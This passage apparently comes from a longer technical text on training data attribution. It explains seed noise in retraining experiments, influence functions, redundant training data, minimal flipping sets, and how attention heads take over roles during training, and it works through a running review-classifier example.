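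## What a retraining experiment can and cannot show

Retraining the review classifier without the 40 mislabelled reviews lowered its margin only slightly, from 2.0 to 1.7 on average. This could be because other data taught the classifier the same thing. But retraining on exactly the same data also changes the margin, so a finding that removing data changed almost nothing can be weak.

Training usually starts from random parameter values and goes through the examples in random order, so changing the random seed changes the parameters and, somewhat, the predictions. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on hundreds of random halves of a dataset, with 20 or 40 seeds for each half, and compared the variance due to the seed with the variance due to the choice of half. For an image classifier trained from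 scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the variance due to the seed was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of half for the median test image. For BERT and GPT-2 small, two language models that started from pretrained parameters, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39.

For a typical CIFAR-10 image, changing the seed affected the score more than replacing one random half of the training data with another. Removing 40 examples changes the training data much less, so a single retraining would provide very little evidence about the effect of removing them.

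### How many pairs of models?

Suppose that the experimenter trains two classifiers from each seed, one on all the data and one without the 40 reviews, and records the difference between their margins. Across the pairs, removal changes the margin by −0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such an average and the true effect, shrinks with the number of pairs:

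standard error = 0.6 / √(number of pairs)

| Pairs | Standard error | 95% confidence interval for the change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | −1.04 to 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.19 | −0.73 to 0.13 |
| 36 | 0.10 | −0.50 to −0.10 |

With five pairs, the interval includes zero, so the reviews may have had no effect, but with 36 pairs it excludes zero. An experimenter needs about 34 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

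Five pairs are still enough to reject the claim that, without these reviews, the average classifier would have called the review positive. The margin would have to fall by 2.0 to flip the average prediction, and the interval's lower end is −1.04. It would take far more runs to tell whether the reviews had any influence.

Pairing helps because it cancels some of the seed noise. Suppose margins vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the two classifiers in each pair come from unrelated seeds, the difference between their margins has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and reaching a standard error of 0.10 takes 200 pairs. If sharing a seed makes their margins correlate at 0.82, the standard deviation falls to √(2 × (1 − 0.82)) = 0.6, and 36 pairs are enough.

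### This model, the average model and the spread

Someone who asks what would have happened without the 40 reviews may be asking about this classifier, the average classifier that the training procedure produces, or the range of classifiers it could produce, and the answers can differ.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, study the particular model. They note that when the seed varies, any prediction about a retrained model has an error that no attribution method can remove:

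average squared error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output between seeds

The training data doesn't determine the second term. Fixing the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness makes that term zero, so the output depends only on the data.

A developer who kept those settings can repeat the original run without the 40 reviews, and the result needs no standard error. This is closer to rerunning the past than averaging over other models is. The developer must still decide whether to let some batches shrink or move later reviews forward to fill the gaps. The two choices produce different training runs, which may give different results.

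MAGIC avoids even this one retraining. It gives every training example a weight, 1 if present and 0 if removed, and works backwards through the steps of the original run to calculate how the final output responds to a small change in each weight. To estimate the effect of removing a set of examples, it adds up the responses to their weights and reverses the sign. Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing random sets and retraining with the same seed. When they removed 1% of the data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions. Earlier methods reached 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than guessing for Gemma.

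The estimates were less accurate when the researchers removed 20% of the data, because a straight-line extrapolation gets worse with distance. The calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it has to be repeated for every prediction. It also requires a training procedure whose output responds smoothly to the weights, and many standard procedures don't meet this requirement. Starting the analysis after a few hundred training steps can help, but the analysis then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps. The tests also used random sets, whereas forty reviews with the same brand and the same labelling error might interact in ways that a random set wouldn't.

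A perfect method for particular models would also give the average effect, since one could apply it to many seeds and average the results. The reverse doesn't hold, because one can't tell from an average which models changed.

An experimenter who reports only the average margin can also miss a change in the spread. For example, removing the reviews might leave the average at 2.0 but raise the standard deviation between seeds from 0.5 to 2.0. If the margins follow a normal distribution, almost every classifier trained on all the data would output "negative", while about 16% of those trained without the reviews would output "positive".

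Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, compare whole distributions of outputs from retrained models, using measures such as the change in the mean, the change in the variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution has to move to become the other. In a small regression problem, removing the training example with the largest Wasserstein distance moved the mean only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more. A different example had the largest effect on the mean. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the researchers selected images whose removal they expected to change the variance but barely move the mean, and retraining confirmed this.

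*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) also scores data by its effect on uncertainty, but it measures the uncertainty of a statistical stand-in for the trained network, not the disagreement between retrained models. A high score is a reason to examine the spread across retrained models, but it doesn't replace the retraining.

Even "without the data" can be ambiguous. In reinforcement learning, a model's behaviour determines some of its later training data, so removing an early example could change what the model sees next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes replaying the recorded later data from letting the altered model collect new data, and gives an example in which the effect of removal has opposite signs in the two cases. Rege advises specifying the counterfactual before judging any estimate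 of it. The review classifier has a fixed dataset, so this ambiguity doesn't arise.

### What an influence score estimates

Because retraining dozens of times is expensive, researchers often estimate the effect of a removal with an influence function. For one training example *k* out of *N*, the estimate is:

change in margin ≈ (1/N) × ∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ)

- ∇ℓₖ(θ) is the gradient of the model's loss, or error, on example *k*. It gives the direction in which the parameters would move to make that error larger. Training on the example pushes against this direction, and removing the example takes the push away.
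- H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average loss over the training data. Multiplying by its inverse turns the missing push into a movement of the parameters, which is small where the data holds them tightly in place and large where the loss is nearly flat.
- ∇m(θ) is the gradient of the margin. It converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the prediction.
- 1/N is the example's share of the training loss.

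Suppose a model has one parameter and 1,000 training examples, and that ∇ℓₖ is −2, H is 0.8 and ∇m is 3. Removing example k changes the parameter by −2 / (0.8 × 1,000) = −0.0025 and the margin by 3 × −0.0025 = −0.0075. The margin changes for forty such examples add up to −0.3.

The derivation requires the loss to have a single lowest point and training to have reached it. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large parameters meets these conditions, and its estimates match retraining well. Neural networks have many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them, so H may have no usable inverse. Researchers usually replace H with a better-behaved approximation and add a small constant, the damping term λ, to each diagonal entry.

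Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what these changes do. They split the mismatch with leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Two are ordinary approximation errors: the straight-line extrapolation and the inexact calculation of the inverse. The other three are differences in what the two methods measure:

- Retraining starts from the initial parameters, while the influence function describes a movement away from the trained ones.
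- Damping penalises large movements.
- If the original training stopped early, further training would change the model even with no data removed, and the influence function leaves this out.

In experiments on classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling, these three differences accounted for most of the mismatch.

What the influence function does track is a quantity that Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of parameters θ that minimises:

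(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − (1/N) ℓₖ(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here θₛ denotes the trained parameters, and Dᵢ measures how far the prediction on training example *i* has moved. We take the trained model and make it worse on example *k*, while penalising changes to its other predictions and to its parameters. For five networks trained on MNIST, influence estimates had a rank correlation of −0.08 to 0.12 with the results of retraining from scratch, and 0.52 to 0.99 with the results of this procedure.

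*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation for models that haven't converged, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes damped influence scores as exact for this quantity, not as approximations to retraining.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues are more optimistic about retraining as a target. They argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy" because removing one example from a large dataset barely shifts the distribution of trained models, so a comparison with a few runs will show a low correlation even if the estimates are good. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the effect of an example's weight over a long training run converges to the influence function, except for movement in directions where the loss is flat. In a regression test, the correlation between the two reached about 90% late in training.

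Both explanations may be partly right, but an influence score can't replace a removal test under either. If the 40 reviews had a combined score of −2.5, enough to flip the prediction, that wouldn't contradict the retrained margin of 1.7. The score describes a classifier that stays close to the original, whereas a retrained classifier can reach "negative" in a different way. Bae and colleagues also found that the extrapolation gets sharply worse as more examples are removed. MAGIC's scores are much better predictors, but we know this only because its developers ran the removals. A high score for a group of examples is a good reason to run a removal test on them.

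### Influence scores on language models

Early results on larger language models were discouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on mixtures containing known kinds of examples, then checked whether influence methods ranked the relevant kind highest. In one mixture, 20 of 250 examples were harmful. For harmful responses from the fine-tuned model, three influence methods ranked a harmful example first in at most 21% of cases. A simpler method, looking for training examples with similar internal activity, succeeded in at least 96%.

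The paper attributes the poor results to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition itself, since a change in parameters needn't produce a corresponding change in behaviour. The harmful examples certainly mattered as a group, since Llama complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on benign examples alone and about 90% after fine-tuning on a mixture of benign and harmful examples. But most of the evaluation tested whether a method could find examples of the expected kind, not whether removing the top-ranked examples changed the response.

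This choice of test affects which method performs best. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution methods by how well they predicted the outputs of GPT-2 small models retrained on random halves of the data. Predictions based on similarity of internal activity had a rank correlation of 0.01 with the actual outputs, compared with 0.34 for LoRIF, which compresses gradients so that influence scores take fewer resources to compute, and 0.39 for a slower influence method. The two studies used different models and data, so this isn't a direct refutation, but it suggests that success in finding similar examples is poor evidence of success in predicting the effect of removing examples.

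Influence methods have since become practical for much larger models. LoRIF applied one to a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Retraining at that scale was infeasible, so the paper took one extra training step on the top-ranked examples and measured whether the response became more likely. This is a data intervention, but it adds weight to examples instead of removing them.

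Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) use no parameter gradients in *STRIDE*. They learn small adjustments to a frozen model, each meant to imitate the effect of training on one subset of the data. They then infer which individual examples would explain the adjustments' effects on a prediction. They report the best agreement with retraining among the methods they compared for pretraining data, in less than a twelfth of the strongest competitors' running time. However, the adjustments only approximate retrained models, so STRIDE's predictions about training examples also need to be checked with removal tests.

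### Making a removal test credible

The LoRIF paper also reports an unusually careful removal test. The test used 1,024 training sequences from Wikipedia text. Fifty of them were chosen at random before any scores were calculated, so that the test wouldn't cover only examples that a method ranked highly. For each of 50 seeds, GPT-2 small was trained once on all the sequences and once with each of the 50 left out in turn, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs. The change in loss was measured on 487 other passages and averaged over the seeds.

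Within each seed, the runs started from the same parameters and used the same batches, apart from any removed sequence. When the researchers removed a sequence, they left its batch with seven sequences instead of eight, so every later batch stayed the same. Refilling the batch would have changed the later batches too, and the two runs being compared would have differed by much more than one example.

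The average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA, the method LoRIF builds on (95% interval 0.353 to 0.377). Influence scores therefore help predict the effects of removal, but they rank individual examples only moderately well. The intervals account for the choice of test passages but not for the choice of the 50 removed sequences or the remaining seed noise, so they are probably too narrow for predicting another experiment's results.

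A second experiment from the same paper shows why a removal needs a matched control, the same intervention on randomly chosen data of equal size. The researchers removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples from the full training set of 232,585 and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Removing the top 1% by LoRIF's ranking raised perplexity by 2.87 on average, and removing the bottom 1% lowered it by 0.68. But a smaller dataset also means fewer training steps, so a comparison with the full-data model reflects both the missing examples and the shorter training. Li, Le and colleagues therefore rely on comparisons between removals of equal size. Perplexity was about 3.5 higher after removing the top 1% than after removing the bottom 1%, and the number of steps can't explain that difference. With only ten test passages and three seeds, the exact figures are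 uncertain.

Seed noise also distorts the evaluation of attribution methods. Vary and colleagues show that it pulls the correlation between predicted and actual outputs towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

In this formula, λ is the ratio of seed variance to data variance, not the damping term, and R is the number of runs on each data subset. With the CIFAR-10 ratio of 3.43, a perfect method would score only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. The ratio must be much larger when the experimenter removes single examples. If it were 1,000, a perfect method would score 0.03 with one run, which may explain some of the near-zero correlations in the 2022 study.

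Running each subset with two seeds is enough to estimate the seed noise and correct for it. The correction reproduced the standard five-seed scores, at the same accuracy, with two to five times fewer retrainings. It works because it estimates the noise from many subsets, so it can't help with a test of one removal on one prediction. In such a test, seed noise doesn't bias the average difference towards zero, but it widens the interval around it, so the experimenter has to run more pairs.

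### Reporting that nothing changed

Now suppose that removing the 40 reviews changes the average margin by −0.02, again with a standard deviation of 0.6. After five pairs, the 95% interval runs from −0.76 to 0.72, so the reviews could still account for more than a third of the original margin. After 36 pairs, it runs from −0.22 to 0.18. The second result supports the claim that the average effect is at most about 0.2, but the first supports hardly any claim. Reporting only "no significant change" hides this difference, so a report should give the number of seeds, what the paired runs shared, and the interval. The share of individual classifiers that flipped is also worth including, in case the spread changed.

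The matched control requires a third classifier for each seed, trained without 40 randomly chosen reviews. Drawing a new random set for each seed prevents one odd set from distorting the comparison. With 36 seeds, this makes 108 training runs. The most important interval is for the difference between the two removals. If it is narrow and close to zero, the suspect reviews mattered no more to the average prediction than 40 randomly chosen ones. Seed noise is then no longer a good explanation for the null result, and it makes sense to check whether the classifier learned the same thing from other reviews.

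## Redundant causes in the training data

Classifiers retrained without the 40 mislabelled reviews still predict "negative". If seed noise can't explain this, the most likely explanation is that other training data can also make a classifier respond to the brand name.

### A hundred reviews with the same lesson

Suppose that a search turns up 60 more mislabelled reviews of this brand, and that all 100 teach the reaction equally well. If *k* of them stay in the training data, the average margin after retraining is:

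margin = 3.11 × (1 − e^(−k/30)) − 1

With none of these reviews, the margin is −1. Each added review closes about 3% of the remaining distance to a ceiling of 2.11, so the first few raise the margin far more than the last few, which barely change it.

| Training data | Reviews kept (k) | Average margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 2.0 | negative |
| Without the named 40 | 60 | 1.7 | negative |
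| Without the other 60 | 40 | 1.3 | negative |
| With any 12 of the 100 | 12 | 0.03 | negative |
| With any 11 of the 100 | 11 | −0.05 | positive |
| Without all 100 | 0 | −1.0 | positive |

Removing the named 40 reviews lowers the score by 0.3 and removing the other 60 lowers it by 0.7, but removing both groups lowers it by 3.0. Someone who tested each group separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered much. Flipping the average prediction requires removing at least 89 of the 100 reviews.

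The 40 named reviews are sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. If the experimenter removes all 100 reviews and then puts back only the 40, the margin rises from −1.0 to 1.3. The 40 reviews therefore contribute 0.3 when added last and 2.3 when added first. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages their contribution over every possible order and gives 1.2. All three figures are correct, but only 0.3 is the change in margin to expect if a developer deletes the 40 reviews and changes nothing else.

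Scores for single reviews are even more misleading. Removing one review from the full set lowers the margin by about 0.004, and a hundred such effects add up to about 0.4, but removing all the reviews lowers it by 3.0. Influence scores have the same weakness. Retraining doesn't solve this problem either, because with the seed noise assumed in the previous section, it would take about 200,000 pairs of models to detect an effect of 0.004 reliably.

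Both overdetermination and preemption can occur during training. If the two groups of reviews are mixed together, both help train the classifier to call reviews of this brand negative. If the classifier trains on the 40 first and learns this from them, its error on the later 60 is already small, so they barely change the parameters. Without the 40, it would have learned the same thing from the 60. A developer who logged the loss on each example can check how large the error on the 60 was when the classifier reached them.

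In either case, the claim that the 40 reviews gave H its reaction is incomplete, but the removal test hasn't shown it to be false. An explanation that included all 100 reviews would predict a flip, and retraining without them would test it.

### Tracing one attention head to its training data

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* tests this kind of clause directly by looking for the training samples that produced a particular head. Chen and colleagues mainly studied induction heads, which help a language model continue repeated patterns. If "A B" has appeared in the text and "A" comes up again, an induction head attends to the "B" that followed the earlier "A" and raises the score of "B" as the next token.

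Their influence score differs from the one in the previous section in two ways. A probe *f*, which measures how well the head does its job, replaces the margin, and the gradients cover only the head's own parameters, θₕ:

score of sample z = −∇f(θₕ)ᵀ C⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z(θₕ)

Here ℓ_z is the loss on the sample, and C approximates the Hessian for those parameters. The score has a minus sign because it describes the effect of giving the sample more weight, not removing it. A positive score means the sample should strengthen the head.

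To probe an induction head, the researchers repeat a random block of tokens and measure how much the head itself adds to the scores of the correct next tokens. Random blocks prevent the model from relying on familiar phrases. Some of a head's parameters determine which tokens it attends to and others determine what it copies from them, so the researchers score the two sets separately and add the results. A simpler probe that measured only where the head attended selected less effective samples.

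Chen and colleagues ran the experiment on the four smallest models in the Pythia family, which have 14 million to 160 million parameters. In each model, the induction head develops abruptly, within roughly a thousand training steps. They scored every sample from those steps, about a million per model, and repeated the training with the same seeds, settings and data order. In some runs, they masked the highest-scoring samples, up to about 10% of the total, so that the model didn't learn from them. In others, they inserted extra copies of those samples.

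Masking the selected samples delayed or weakened the head's development and duplicating them sped it up, while masking or duplicating random samples had little effect. Duplicating the selected samples worked better than inserting text with the same repeated word pairs and triples, so simple repetition does not fully explain their effect. For the smallest model, the researchers also ablated the head at successive stages of the retraining and measured the effect on a copying task. The ablation effects tracked the head's attention scores, so the data and component interventions agreed about the head while it was forming.

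But the delay didn't last, and the heads eventually reached similar scores whether the samples were masked or duplicated. In another run, the researchers masked a random 95% of the samples in part of the formation period, and the head still developed noticeably. They describe its eventual formation as a "collective property" of the training data.

Their other results also suggest that the high-scoring samples are largely interchangeable, like the hundred reviews. The top 10% of samples accounted for at most half of the total influence. High-scoring samples appeared evenly throughout the period, and samples from one stretch of training could replace those from another. Many were fragments of code, LaTeX or database records, and some were gibberish such as "AczgAczgAczg", which still contains a pattern to copy.

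Those samples affected when the induction head formed, which counts as causal influence in Lewis's later theory. But they don't explain why the finished model has an induction head, since it would have developed one anyway. The paper calls the samples "necessary for circuit development", which is too strong for the finished model. Removing them might well change a prediction made by a checkpoint saved halfway through the formation period, but might not affect predictions from a much later checkpoint. An explanation of one prediction should therefore specify which checkpoint made it.

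The score also leaves out some relevant data. An induction head relies on another head, in an earlier layer, that tracks which token came before the current one. The score covers only the induction head's own parameters, so it doesn't count a sample's effect on the earlier head. Chen and colleagues chose this restriction deliberately, because tracing influence through every connected head would add a lot of noise.

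### When the obvious data is the wrong data

A keyword search would find the 60 extra reviews, since they name the same brand. Real substitutes can be much harder to recognise. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five small language models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 15 grammatical phenomena. Each test item is a pair of sentences, such as "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores", and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability.

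For each phenomenon, the researchers used rules to find the direct evidence, meaning training sentences that contain the construction. They then used an influence function to rank the remaining sentences by how much they supported the model's preference for the grammatical versions. They called the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the data, indirect evidence, and retrained each model without them, keeping the same initial parameters and data order. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

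Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the random sentences did, for every phenomenon in every model. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by a median of 0.3.

For five phenomena, the training data contained at least 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, so the researchers could remove an equal number of those sentences instead. The table gives the five models' average accuracy in per cent.

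| Phenomenon | Nothing removed | Random sentences removed | Direct evidence removed | Indirect evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement with regular and irregular plurals | 92.6 | 93.1 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 64.2 |
| Agreement across a phrase such as "of lights" | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Passive verbs | 86.9 | 86.6 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
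| Quantifiers such as "at least" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 40.1 |

In every row, removing sentences that don't show the construction hurt more than removing the same number that do. But the comparison favours the indirect evidence, because the researchers selected it for its influence and chose the direct evidence at random. They also left some direct evidence in place, removing only 13% of it for agreement across a phrase such as "of lights" and 87% for agreement across a relative clause, where accuracy was still 69.1%.

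Direct evidence was more common among the most influential sentences than in the data as a whole, but it made up no more than about a third of the top 60,000 for any phenomenon, and usually far less. An experimenter who removes only direct evidence may therefore leave most of the most influential sentences in the data.

Some of the indirect evidence is easy to understand. "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helps a model match "themselves" with a plural subject, even though its subject lacks the relative clause found in the test sentences. Other sentences count as indirect evidence because of narrow rules. A sentence containing "those products" is indirect evidence for agreement between "those" and its noun only because "products" isn't on the test's word list.

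The indirect evidence resembled the test sentences more in structure than in vocabulary. Across the 11 phenomena where the comparison was informative, it met the rules' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. Its word overlap with the test sentences was only 15% to 33% higher than that of the random sentences. When Dai and colleagues instead removed the 60,000 sentences with the greatest word overlap, accuracy usually changed little. Similarly, a search for the brand name might miss reviews that led the classifier to treat mentions of the brand's parent company or one of its products as negative.

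The amount of redundant evidence also varied between types of sentence. On sentences in which "only" permits a word like "ever", the models scored 82% with the indirect evidence and 42% without it. On sentences beginning with "there", their score fell only from 96% to 92%. Scores tended to fall more for abilities that the models had learned poorly, but the "only" result shows that good performance can depend on a small part of the data.

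Dai and colleagues warn that influence functions may miss redundancy within a group of sentences, and the hundred reviews illustrate why. Their removals show that the selected sentences mattered together, but the lower-ranked sentences may have been important too.

### Do influence scores find the right data?

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, reversed this procedure. They first removed the data that showed a grammatical construction or supported a fact, and retrained the model to check that it had lost the ability. They then tested whether influence scores for the original model identified the removed data.

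The first step worked better for grammar than for facts. For three of the four constructions, filtering reduced the larger models' accuracy to around chance or below. For facts, the researchers removed sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland". They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the names, unless that name was too common. Accuracy on 3,221 facts well supported in Wikipedia still fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

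The average drop of three points is the net result of larger losses and gains, so it is very weak evidence about whether the training sentences for one disputed fact mattered. The filtered model failed on 261 facts that the full model had learned, roughly 40% of the supported facts the full model knew, and it gained others that the full model had got wrong. The researchers suggest that these gains occur because a removed name, such as "Warsaw", no longer competes with the correct answers to other questions. They trained each version only once, so seed noise may account for some of the changes. The facts that survived could have had support under names that the filter missed, or the model could have guessed them from what is usually true.

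The researchers tested the influence scores only on cases where the full model succeeded and the filtered one failed. They ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct answer than an incorrect one, then measured what share of the top ten came from the removed data. Across the three influence methods they tried, the highest share was 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for words such as "himself" and 35% for facts. A plain keyword search reached 100% for "himself".

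Many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the answer. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences from one method mentioned only one of the two names. Sindlinger and colleagues call such examples indirectly relevant, but they didn't remove them and retrain, so it isn't clear which ones contributed to the answer. The grammar results from Dai and colleagues suggest that sentences like these can matter a lot. A low score in this evaluation may therefore be partly due to a narrow definition of the right data.

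### The smallest set that flips the prediction

Another approach is to look for the fewest training examples whose removal would change the prediction. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, proposed two ways to do this. The simpler one uses an influence function to estimate how removing each example would change the predicted probability, then adds up these changes, starting with the largest, until the total is enough to flip the prediction. The other method starts with the resulting set, adjusts the parameters as if those examples were gone, recalculates their influence, and searches for a smaller set among them.

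They tested both on five text-classification tasks using logistic regression. For movie reviews, represented by word counts, the second method found a set for 78% of the test reviews, and retraining without that set flipped the prediction every time. The sets contained an average of 151 of the 6,920 training examples. The method was less reliable on other tasks. For tweets represented by features from BERT, it found a set in 90% of cases, but removal flipped the prediction in only 68%. For student essays, it found a set about a tenth of the time.

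Sometimes removing one training example was enough to change a prediction. The classifier had wrongly labelled as negative a review that praised a film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". It would have labelled the review correctly if its training data had not included one particular negative review, which described another film as a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use such sets of training examples to contest automated decisions, for example by arguing that an essay grader had relied on an irrelevant essay.

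For the hundred reviews, the smallest flipping set contains 89, but neither method would find it. Both start by adding up individual effects, and all 100 total only about 0.4, while a flip needs 2.0. If no other data affected the margin, the search would report that no flipping set exists. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is robust, especially when many training examples are redundant. Removing data in stages and retraining each time would work better, because once 60 of the reviews are gone, removing another lowers the margin by about 0.027, seven times as much as at the start.

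Even when a search finds a set that flips the prediction, Yang and colleagues point out that other sets may flip it too. Any 89 of the 100 reviews would do, which gives about 140 trillion smallest sets, so finding one of them is no reason to blame those 89 reviews rather than the other 11. If training is random, the set can also change with the random seed. Their experiments covered only models whose loss has a single lowest point, so the success rates may not carry over to neural networks.

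A flipping set may also be unrelated to the proposed explanation. Removing enough ordinary negative reviews could make the classifier more likely to answer "positive" while H still responded to the brand name. This would show that the answer depends on those reviews, but not where H's response came from.

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, changed the labels of training examples instead of removing them. In three of the five tasks, their method found a set of examples to relabel for nearly every test case, usually less than 2% of the training data. Retraining confirmed that the prediction flipped for between 51% and 87% of the sets, depending on the task. These models were also logistic regressions. Relabelling is a stronger intervention than removal because it takes away evidence for the original answer and adds evidence for the other one.

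They also planted a known cause in a set of loan records by relabeling as defaulters most of the good borrowers who had an arbitrary "tag X". When the model then misclassified a good borrower with this tag, planted errors made up an average of 60% of the flipping set, compared with 23% for misclassified borrowers with another tag. The search was a useful guide to the source of the errors, but about 40% of the examples it selected were not planted errors.

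### When another head learns the job

Retraining can also change which component produces the reaction to the brand name. In self-repair, the backup comes from a network whose parameters are already fixed. When a model is retrained, the reaction can develop in a different head during training. If H doesn't respond to the brand name in the new classifier, training on the remaining 60 reviews may have produced the reaction in another head instead.

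The Pythia models provide some direct evidence of this. In the smallest one, the data interventions by Chen and colleagues changed the strength of the induction heads but not which heads performed induction. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger. As a preliminary observation, the researchers suggest that larger models can redistribute a role among redundant heads.

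A component's importance can also change within a single training run, with no change to the training data. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ablated each of Pythia-1B's 144 components at 154 saved checkpoints and measured the effect on a task that requires closing nested brackets. The effects of different components were only partly correlated across checkpoints, with a median rank correlation of 0.47 between pairs, so which components matter most can depend on the checkpoint.

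*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) gives clearer evidence that one head can take over from another, in this case for subject–verb agreement. Early in the training of Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 were the most important. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become more important than either, and it remained so until training ended at step 143,000. In every model examined, the three most important heads at the end were a different set from the top three at step 2,000. The most important heads often changed even after the model's performance had stabilised.

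*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that some heads were important early in training, then lost influence as others came to carry the same information about ambiguous nouns. It calls this "passing the baton". Different heads also specialised under different random seeds, so a role can end up in another head even when the training data stays the same. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) found that heads that specialised in factual questions often became inactive again or took on more general roles.

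These changes also complicate the data clause. Suppose that the 40 reviews first produced the reaction in another head, and H took it over later, while the classifier was learning from the other 60. Ablating H in the finished classifier would still flip the answer, but the reviews that first produced the reaction would not be the data that built H. A developer who kept checkpoints from the original run can check when H began to respond to the brand name, and whether another head did so earlier.

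## Interventions of different strength and kind

A flip in one test and no flip in another may conflict less than they appear to, even after we rule out seed noise and redundant data. Whether a prediction flips depends on its margin as well as the cause. The tests also differ in strength, and some add something to the model while others remove something.

### What a flip leaves out

The review in the running example has a margin of 2.0. A cause that contributes 1.5 to this margin can't flip the prediction on its own, since removing it leaves 0.5. Another review of the same brand might have a margin of 0.2. If removing the 40 mislabelled reviews lowers this margin by 0.3, as it does in the running example, the margin falls to −0.1 and the prediction flips. The mislabelled reviews have the same effect on both margins, but a list of flipped predictions would include only the second review.

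The threshold can also exaggerate a disagreement between tests. If ablating a head lowered a margin of 2.0 by 2.1 and removing some data lowered it by 1.9, only the ablation would flip the prediction, although the two effects are almost equal. For the original review, the effects do differ substantially. Ablating H lowers the margin by 3.0, while removing the 40 reviews lowers it by 0.3.

A single flip means even less with retraining. Suppose margins follow a normal distribution across seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.0. About 4.5% of classifiers trained without the 40 reviews will then predict "positive", but so will about 2.3% of those trained on all the data.

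Reporting the change in margin avoids the threshold and puts all three tests on the same outcome scale, but it can still mislead. If a retrained classifier's scores are all 15% smaller, its margin on this review will be 1.7 instead of 2.0, even if it learned the same thing about the brand. Comparing margins on unrelated reviews would reveal the overall shrinkage. A ceiling inside the network can also hide a cause, as it did with the two redundant heads.

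The change in margin measures an intervention's effect, not its size. There is no common unit for comparing the removal of 2.5% of the training data with the ablation of one of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Comparing percentages doesn't help, because ablation removes everything the head does on that input, while the model can still learn from the other 97.5% of the data whatever it would have learned from the missing examples.

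### Response curves

We can compare interventions by applying each at several strengths and plotting the results. Suppose turning H's output down lowers the margin linearly, from 2.0 at full strength to −1.0 at zero. Using the hundred mislabelled reviews from the previous section, we can then calculate how far we would have to turn H down to match each removal.

| Mislabelled reviews removed | Average margin after retraining | Output of H that gives the same margin |
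|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 40 | 1.7 | 90% |
| 60 | 1.3 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 89 | −0.05 | 32% |
| 100 | −1.0 | 0% |

Removing 40 of the reviews has the same effect as turning H down by a tenth, so it is no surprise that fully ablating H has a larger effect. The effect of turning H down also grows in proportion to the reduction, whereas about half of the effect of removing all 100 reviews comes from the last 20.

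This exchange rate applies only to one prediction, and two interventions can have equal effects through different mechanisms. Measuring it also takes a lot of compute, since six points on the data curve with 36 seeds each require 216 training runs.

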